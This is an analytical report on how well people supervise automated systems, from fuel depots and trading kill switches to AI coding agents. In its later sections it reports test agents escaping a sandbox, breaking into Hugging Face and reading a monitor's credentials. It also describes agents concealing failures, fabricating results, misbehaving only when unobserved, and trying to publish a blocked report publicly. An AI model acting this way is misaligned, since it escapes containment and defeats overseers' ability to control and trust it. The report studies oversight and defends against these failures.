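The gauge and the switch had separate sensors, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers failed to monitor either properly. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, and nobody had found out why. Because the switch was already disabled, any overfill the gauge missed would reach the roof unless a person noticed.

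The screen also had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. The first people to notice the vapour were tanker drivers and members of the public. Staff then pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

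The Competent Authority concludes that protection against overfilling should not rely on operators responding to alarms and should be independent of the equipment they use every day. The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* also calls for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in its tanks. This is good advice, since a working switch would have closed the valves regardless of what the control room noticed. But Buncefield is also evidence against relying on automatic protection that nobody in charge understands. The depot already relied on a switch, rather than its operators, as the last protection against overfilling, and the switch depended on a contractor fitting a padlock.

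### Practising with failures

Seeing a system fail can make people check it more carefully, as it did in experiments by Bahner and colleagues. The Buncefield staff had seen their gauge fail many times, and their response partly fit this pattern. One supervisor asked for a back-up switch, and staff brought a small alarm clock into the control room, which they sometimes used to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full.

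They still relied on the gauge because, unlike the participants in those experiments, they had little else to check it against. They also learned to free the gauge quickly by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. This worked so well that they didn't always report the fault. People who experience failures can therefore learn to live with a fault if they have no good way to check for it or get it repaired.

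Training can avoid this by showing people a failure together with the right response. A trainer with a simulator could freeze a level reading while the flow continues, and let the operators discover the mismatch. In other sessions, the trainer could silence an alarm or have the computer suggest a wrong diagnosis. The variety matters because, in the experiments, people who experienced one type of failure did not get better at catching another.

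Training operators on simulated faults is probably one of the better remedies for complacency, and it costs far less than an explosion. But the evidence comes mainly from short laboratory sessions, and it is unclear how long the benefit lasts or how much it helps experienced crews. Simulator training can also become routine, as it had for the pipeline operators who misread a rupture in Michigan for 17 hours. If every session contains a fault, operators learn to expect faults in the simulator but may still not expect them at work.

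### Limits on orders

Trading firms rely more on automatic limits than factories do because their faults develop faster. Since 2011, the US SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, has required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. Each firm chooses its own figures.

The EU's technical standard, which traders call RTS 6, is more detailed. Its formal name is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Before an order reaches the market, the firm's system must check at least four things:

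- whether the price is within a set range
- whether the order's value is unusually large
- whether the number of shares or contracts is unusually large
- whether the firm is sending too many messages to the exchange.

Firms must also have a throttle that counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. A similar limit of 1,000 trades per customer order would have held Knight's router to at most 212,000 trades that morning, instead of about 4 million.

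Sometimes a firm wants to place an order that its controls have blocked. RTS 6 allows this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it, which takes the decision away from the trader who may have made the mistake. At Citigroup, the trader could dismiss hundreds of soft warnings by clicking a button, without anyone else's approval.

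The best evidence that hard limits work comes from Citigroup, where they blocked $248 billion of the mistaken basket before anyone noticed the error. But if a limit blocks too many good orders, traders will press for a higher one.

Neither rule guaranteed that firms would set good limits. The US rule was in force when Knight's router failed, and RTS 6 applied to Citigroup in 2022. Firms seldom publish how many mistaken orders they block, so it is hard to tell how much the rules have reduced losses overall.

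### Kill switches and the people who watch

Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately. To cancel only the faulty ones, it needs to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Knight's staff could not work this out quickly.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades or stop a faulty program from sending new orders, so RTS 6 also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing any remaining orders and positions. Firms must be able to do this without disrupting the market, which may be difficult if many of them stop at once, as they did in the 2010 flash crash.

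Someone also has to decide to use the switch. The European Commission requires firms to have a policy on its use and to keep their compliance staff in contact with the people who can operate the switch. Knight's engineers had no such guidance. A policy might require anyone on the desk to stop an algorithm if its position is twice the expected size and nobody can explain why within a minute. Like Toyota's cord, this would let people act before they have a diagnosis.

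The trader in charge of an algorithm, who knows what it is meant to do, must watch it while it trades. A risk team that does not report to the trader must watch it too. If something goes wrong, the monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds.

The five-second limit applies only to the machine, while staff must respond "in a timely manner", with no fixed deadline. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second delay would cost about $850,000, and each further minute about $10 million. Faster alerts would have made almost no difference at Citigroup, where nobody acted on the alerts that arrived within six seconds.

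### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA compared each firm's self-assessment with the requirements of RTS 6, then asked for more data and met the firms. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many firms, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's servers.

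The weaknesses were mostly in the work that people do around these controls. At some firms:

- nobody had clearly defined or recorded who was responsible for the limits
- compliance staff did not understand the controls or the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders
- tests in simulated markets covered too few situations
- a small number of staff had to deal with a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

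Most firms understood their obligations, and their assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. The FCA also found good practice, such as testing a new algorithm with small pilot trades before using it fully. It later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had asked two of the firms to formally attest that they would make the necessary progress.

The review's findings on the limits are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the limits would stop the next mistake. The review covers only ten firms and relies heavily on documents and interviews, which might not have revealed the gap in Citigroup's limits.

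FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that American regulators found some brokers had set unreasonable capital and credit limits under the market access rule and had not documented their justification. A firm that could not survive a $50 million loss gets little protection from a limit that allows a $5 billion position. According to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, FINRA also expects firms to document any changes to their limits during the day. Such records might have prompted Citigroup to review the price threshold it had loosened during the pandemic.

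### Which decisions people kept

Both industries let machines decide when to stop in situations where an instrument could measure the danger, stopping was safer than continuing, and a person might respond too late. A nearly full petrol tank meets all three conditions, as does an order 1,000 times larger than a trading desk's usual trades.

People kept the decisions that depend on knowing what someone intended or why something happened. A limit responds the same way to a $3 billion order whether it is a typing error or a client's genuine request, and a trip responds the same way to a high reading whether the tank is full or the sensor is broken. A trip usually stops the process first, and people investigate afterwards. People then normally decide whether to restart, because the machine can't detect whether anyone has found the cause. Exchanges are an exception, since their circuit breakers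 resume trading after a set time.

Toyota divided the work between machines and workers differently because stopping its line caused little loss. Machines stop for the faults they can detect, and any worker may stop the line for the rest. Most refineries and trading firms could not let everyone stop every process, but they could allow it where a false alarm would cause little loss.

People also continued to set the limits, test the trips and approve the overrides. This work suits them better than stepping in suddenly during an emergency, because they can take their time and ask a colleague to check. But a limit that is too high or a switch that is disabled can go unnoticed for years, whereas an operator who fails to close a valve sees the result within the hour. The industries therefore still depend on human attention, but they need more of it before anything goes wrong.

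Some of that dependence is avoidable. After Buncefield, the switch's manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the working position, so the switch no longer depends on someone replacing a padlock.

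## How well do people supervise AI systems so far?

The most direct measurements so far come from people supervising AI agents that write software. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in a series of actions, with little step-by-step direction. Programmers took up agents early, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, attributes nearly half of the agent actions on the company's public platform to software engineering. Researchers can also plant a fault in a program and count how many supervisors find it, which would be unsafe in a running refinery.

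### Approving one command at a time

Anthropic designed Claude Code, its programming agent, to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. This puts it at level 5 on the scale of automation described earlier, because it acts only after a person approves. To test how well people supervise it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The resulting failure rate of 86.4% is far higher than the roughly 10% that chemical engineers normally assume for operators responding to an alarm.

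Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check that blocks risky actions and lets the rest through. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The company's figures imply the following overlap.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for oversight is synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. Testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. So the two safeguards tended to fail on the same commands, probably because some commands looked less dangerous than others.

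The testers got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This looks like what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. But some of the drop could be because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic itself reported all of these results, to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a real customer database might check commands more carefully. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for auto mode in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. One customer reported that auto mode had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions,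 but did not say how many of those blocks were justified. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate for clearly dangerous commands is so low that the real figure could be several times higher and still be poor.

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests if only one command in 1,000 were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, which suggests they engage more with decisions about what to build than with a long series of small permissions, though they may reject a plan just because they want something else.

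Many users have stopped approving individual commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. Without an automatic check, commands in these users' sessions would probably run unchecked.

### Letting the agent run and stepping in

More experienced users give agents more freedom. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, also self-reported, newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures less favorably, reporting that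 experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Neither reading shows how many errors users caught. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Nobody counted the times users should have interrupted but did not, so the rise from 5% to 9% could reflect better supervision or more ambitious work.

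People also seem to rarely watch agents closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, found that developers did little monitoring in real time and put more effort into planning with the agent beforehand and reviewing its work afterwards. This is sensible, given how hard it is to stay alert, but an error with immediate consequences may do its damage before anyone reviews the work.

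The agent itself detects some problems. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Such stops are also unlikely to catch mistakes the agent makes with high confidence.

### Reviewing work that looks finished

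If developers mostly check an agent's work at the end, they need to find its mistakes then. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 36 people, most of them intermediate programmers, could do this. Each completed six short tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes defective. Participants readily noticed the defects that made an automatic test fail. The other defects were silent, meaning that the code passed the test but broke one of the written requirements.

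Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed (79%). In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

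Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these steps. They did extra checking in all but six of the misses, so most misses did not come from idleness. They often checked the wrong thing, for instance by asking the agent whether its own code was correct. In five cases they had the evidence on the screen and misread it, the same error that Manzey and colleagues found in their simulated process plant.

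Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The rate varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, although part of that extra time probably went into repairing it.

People improved after seeing their own mistakes. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but they chose better what to check. The effect of a visible failure may fade much sooner. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak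 evidence at most.

Drawing on earlier research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the abilities supervisors need, so oversight gets worse with practice. They want developers to add pauses at important points, and employers to rotate supervisors and keep their skills fresh. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at fixing defects, which does not support the claim. But the experiment had too few participants (36) to reveal a modest effect, and it did not follow them for long enough to see a decline in skill.

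### A company that doubled its output

Laboratory tasks last minutes and carry low stakes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at work in a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version.

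The company achieved the doubling it wanted. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% were labeled as AI-written. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the amount of code, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
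| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages are shares of a total that tripled. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65 even though the percentage fell. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

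The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, which developers usually do when the change has caused trouble, did not rise. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share left unmerged grew by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. They reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which counts against the fear that thinner review would quickly fill the company's products with obvious faults.

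The remaining review could have become less effective without changing the revert rate. Suppose that ten of every 100 changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught eight, leaving two to revert later. If AI now writes better code, so that only four in 100 are faulty, reviewers could catch just two, or 50% of faults instead of 80%, and the revert rate would stay the same. Alternatively, reviewers may never have caught many faults, in which case reviewing less would let few extra faults through. Reverts also depend on somebody noticing the fault. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, failures in service and code that will be hard to maintain.

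Human reviewers seem to have taken AI's work seriously when they did look at it. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. But to learn how many faults reviewers catch, the company would have to plant some, as See did with her foil tabs.

Data from other organisations are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and finds that human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code. This may mean that they pay less attention, but the rate would also fall if they wrote the same number of comments on longer pull requests. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. People also reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted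 pull requests than of other pull requests, typically by 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific developers may account for it.

In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Yet *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, and that skipping review of agents' work has become less common. Both can be true if a few projects merge most of the unreviewed pull requests. For example, if nine projects each review all ten of their pull requests and a tenth project merges 910 without review, 91% of all pull requests go unreviewed, but the typical project reviews everything.

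The number of comments is also an ambiguous measure of how carefully people review code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents and found that pull requests from four of them received more comments than human ones, although people merged all five agents' work faster on average. Reviewers could have been more attentive, or the code could have had more problems.

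### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. Its technical report describes several earlier occasions when people or software noticed that the isolation was failing. The table combines OpenAI's account with timelines in Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

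| Date | What happened | Who noticed or responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | Agents behave suspiciously on the research network | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff link it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal system | Monitoring raises an alert; staff find that agents have taken control of the system and shut it down the same day |
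| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it | OpenAI asks whether it was affected by the attack |
| 19 July | | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | | OpenAI links that activity to Hugging Face |

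OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face stopped the agents in about two days, without knowing whose they were. This was the clearest successful intervention in the episode, but by then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 20 to 25 seconds on average, so even a response that was quick by human standards left time for thousands of actions.

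Software triggered an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and staff investigated promptly but then made the wrong decision. They had an innocent explanation available, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. The pipeline operators in Michigan made a similar mistake when they attributed their alarms to a harmless break in the flow. A rule that any activity outside the test area stops the test would have removed the need for staff to judge whether the activity was innocent.

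The response on 5 July was better. Staff shut down the affected system within a day of the overload, withdrew the agents' access and closed the weakness they had found. But they treated the incident as a fault in one piece of software. Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating and sharing what they learned, so testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages in late May. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

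Even on 20 July, the final step depended partly on luck. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some stolen login credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI ran the tests without the automatic safeguards in its commercial products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It says these safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is easier to recognise an attack after studying it for a month than to pick it out among thousands of legitimate tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This doesn't mean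 that the agents interfered with the tool, but it does mean that the tool was not independent of the agents it monitored.

Most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in, but not the decision to let the test continue in June or the discovery on 19 July.

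### Breaches that came to light later

According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had broken into real systems during testing. If the companies found these breaches only by looking back after OpenAI's announcement, their supervisors missed them while the tests were running.

Anthropic has also published three cases in which auto mode stopped its staff's agents from doing harm. In one, an agent had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of processors. In another, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next, so the user could take as long as they liked to decide. Anthropic selected these successes, so they have the opposite bias to accident reports and don't show how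 often the check fails.

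## Does the evidence from factories and markets apply to advanced AI?

A refinery keeps running while its operators work out what is wrong, whereas an AI agent that stops to ask permission usually waits for an answer. This difference makes AI easier to supervise, but others make it harder.

| Feature | Effect of AI on supervision | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Easier, because most work can wait | An agent that is already doing damage |
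| Reversibility | Easier while the agent works on a copy | Anything that affects the outside world |
| Rarity of faults | Easier for now, because mistakes are common | Dangerous faults, which are rare |
| Clarity of faults | Harder | Actions that software can count or forbid |
| Supervisor's expertise | Harder | Work that is easier to check than to do |
| Control over what the supervisor sees | Much harder | Records that the agent can't alter |

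### Work that can wait

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted every 20 to 25 seconds on average, whereas Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. Agents act more slowly than trading systems but faster than most faults develop in a chemical plant. Their speed matters less, however, because pausing them can be safe. A half-written program, for example, is no more dangerous after an hour. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest letting supervisors slow a system's outputs.

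The main drawback of slowing an agent is lost output. If an agent makes 300 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, one day's changes need 25 hours of review. A company can hire more reviewers, let most changes through unread, or limit the agent to the 96 changes that one person can review in eight hours. No physical constraint prevents a company from limiting its agent, but the software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output and reviewed a smaller share of it.

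Faas and colleagues gave 12 people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

AI developers have a further advantage because an agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't affect real systems. If it deletes the wrong files there, someone can restore them. Nobody can undo an explosion, and Knight could reverse its trades only at a heavy loss. But a sandbox helps only if it contains the agent, and OpenAI's failed to do so. A sandbox also can't contain an action meant to affect the outside world, such as paying a supplier. For such actions, Mitchell and colleagues recommend requiring explicit verification before the agent proceeds, perhaps with a choice of several options instead of one to accept or reject.

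### Planting faults to find out who notices

Agents still make ordinary mistakes often enough to give their supervisors regular practice, which refinery operators lack. Dangerous mistakes are rarer, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved one. If agents improve, ordinary mistakes will become rare too, and supervisors will be in much the same position as the operators Bainbridge described.

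Companies can offset this by inserting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, into an agent's work. If a developer reviews 200 actions a day and one in 20,000 is dangerous, the developer will see a real danger about once every 100 working days. If the company also adds two harmless imitations a day, it can measure 100 responses in ten weeks. The plant with the sticking valve would need 1,000 years to measure as many. A reviewer who misses too many imitations can take a break, move to other work or get more training.

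Planted errors have drawbacks. Reviewers will learn to catch only one kind unless the errors vary. Planted errors may also make people distrust the agent, as Bainbridge warned. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. If a company paid reviewers by their catch rate, they might also learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones.

### Judging work you could not have done

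An operator can check a tank's level against a limit, but AI systems often produce long texts or programs that, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, have no single correct answer to check against. An action that looks alarming may also be legitimate, which is why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June. Companies can still set clear limits on things software can measure, such as how many files an agent may delete or whether it may reach the internet.

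The supervisor's limited expertise is a more lasting problem. A tank's controller does a calculation that its operator could do by hand, and Citigroup's trader knew that the basket should have been worth $58 million. But people often want an AI system because it can do something better than they can. Sterz and colleagues note the irony of then asking those people to oversee a system that was supposed to overcome their imperfections.

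The gap matters less where work is easier to check than to do. Someone who could not plan the shortest delivery route can still confirm that it visits every address.

Supervisors can also ask an AI system for its reasons, which the Milford Haven operators could not do with their valve. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. A reason is most useful when it includes a claim that the supervisor can check independently. For example, if an agent says it deleted a file because there was a second copy, the supervisor can look for the copy, but there is little to check if the agent says that deleting the file seemed safest.

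### When the system can alter the evidence

The displays at Milford Haven and Citigroup were wrong by accident, and their errors weren't timed to escape notice. AI agents, however, can produce false evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they could not reach, or fabricating files. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems there. Spoofing is the closest precedent in the earlier cases, since sham orders also mislead whoever is watching the screen.

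Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could unintentionally make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal, and a tired overseer may approve anything that reads confidently. The next version might then produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim, and get even less scrutiny. This feedback loop couldn't happen with a pressure gauge, which isn't trained on its operator's approval, but it is still a hypothesis that nobody has measured from start to finish.

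If an agent can choose when to misbehave, the usual measures of reliability may be misleading. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of planted errors in tests. That may be a fair estimate of how often the reviewer would miss a valve that sticks at random, but an agent that acted harmfully only when it expected to go unnoticed could avoid detection far more often.

Random inspection makes such predictions harder. A reviewer who inspects a random 10% of an agent's actions has a 96% chance of inspecting at least one harmful action if there are 30, but only a 10% chance if there is just one. The reviewer must also see what the agent did, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's summaries with the raw logs.

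Other software can check every action without the fatigue that affects people, and Anthropic's automatic check blocked dangerous commands far more often than its human testers refused them. Like a plant's trip system, such a monitor should be independent of what it checks, with its own copy of the logs and credentials that the agent can't read. OpenAI's monitoring tool did not meet this standard. It is also unclear how independent a monitor can be if it is an AI model trained similarly to the agent, because both might make the same mistakes.

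### Oversight that works under stated conditions

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this evidence. Sterz and colleagues argue that human oversight can work, and that a person is effective at it if and only if they meet four conditions. The accidents described earlier illustrate what happens when one of these conditions isn't met.

| Condition | Meaning | Where it was missing or weak |
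|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | Buncefield, where nobody had connected the emergency stop button |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and what to do about it | Milford Haven, where the display showed a closed valve as open |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | Texas City, where the board operator had worked 29 days in a row |
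| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Bayer, where staff under pressure to restart bypassed safety devices |

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. By the same reasoning, it is unfair to blame someone whose only control was a disconnected button. Elish makes a similar point about crumple zones.

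Whether a supervisor has good intentions depends partly on how the company designs the job. In one of their examples, a hiring manager must check an AI system for unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite candidates who look less suitable. Someone who both uses and supervises an AI agent has a similar conflict, because they want the task finished.

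They also cite evidence that dividing the work well between people and machines helps. In one method, the machine proposes a set of answers that has a known minimum chance of including the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, limiting people's choices in this way made the joint decisions more accurate.

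The four conditions are useful as a checklist but less useful for prediction. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, since this varies with the context, so an investigator can nearly always find a missing condition after a failure. Citigroup's trader could have cancelled the basket, had the $196 billion total on the screen and faced no deadline. If the trader met the conditions, they were not enough. If inattention counts as a lack of self-control, the trader did not meet them, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

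### Evidence before use

Green (2021), writing about algorithms used by governments, is more sceptical. He argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. For example, an agency could buy an unreliable program for assessing benefit claims, require an official to approve each result, and blame the official for the errors. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

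Green wants institutions to be mainly responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

Claude Code's permission requests illustrate why evidence should come first, since they looked like a reasonable safeguard until Anthropic tested them. A rule like Green's would have required such a test before anyone relied on the requests.

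The proposal would be difficult to apply more widely. AI companies replace their models often, and testing one version may provide little information about the next. Public approval of every new version is hard to imagine outside government. Blocking a flawed algorithm also leaves the decision to officials, who make mistakes too, so a fair assessment would have to compare their mistakes with the algorithm's.

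### Overseers who get worse

Mitchell and colleagues add that oversight may deteriorate even if it works at first, because supervising an agent weakens the abilities the job requires. Besides the pauses and job rotation described earlier, their proposed remedies include:

- asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- asking questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind
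- checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much
- assigning oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

They also respond to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of its plan. Another objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody will need to supervise them. They answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the approval of inattentive people could make the problem worse.

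Their concern is plausible, but the evidence that agents in particular cause this decline is still limited, and includes developers' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign of one, though their experiment was small and short. Some of the remedies, such as planted errors and separate reviewers, would be useful even if skills declined very little. But people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, so companies that compete on convenience have a reason not to build them.

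The three positions are largely compatible. A company could design the job around the four conditions, test its reviewers with planted errors before launch, and repeat the test every few months. They differ mainly on what to do when nobody has run the test. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before specifying what would make it effective, while Green would not let an agency rely on it without evidence. Green's position seems more reasonable where a missed fault could cause irreversible harm.

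### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act takes an approach closer to that of Sterz and colleagues. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law's provision on human oversight, says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. The provider, which supplies the system, must build in suitable measures, identify measures for the organisation using it to adopt, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

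- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on the system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

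These requirements cover power and knowledge better than the other two conditions. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to good intentions, and nothing in this list about understanding the system's input data. They also think it odd to name automation bias but not other psychological problems, such as exhaustion.

The AI Act's requirement on automation bias is probably too weak to change much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias, so awareness of it is unlikely to be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. If a hospital gave a doctor 15 seconds to check each scan, a warning in the provider's manual would help little. The requirement is also hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements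 in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is difficult to define when overseers recognise the bias. An overseer could answer every question about the bias correctly in training and still approve a bad recommendation later.

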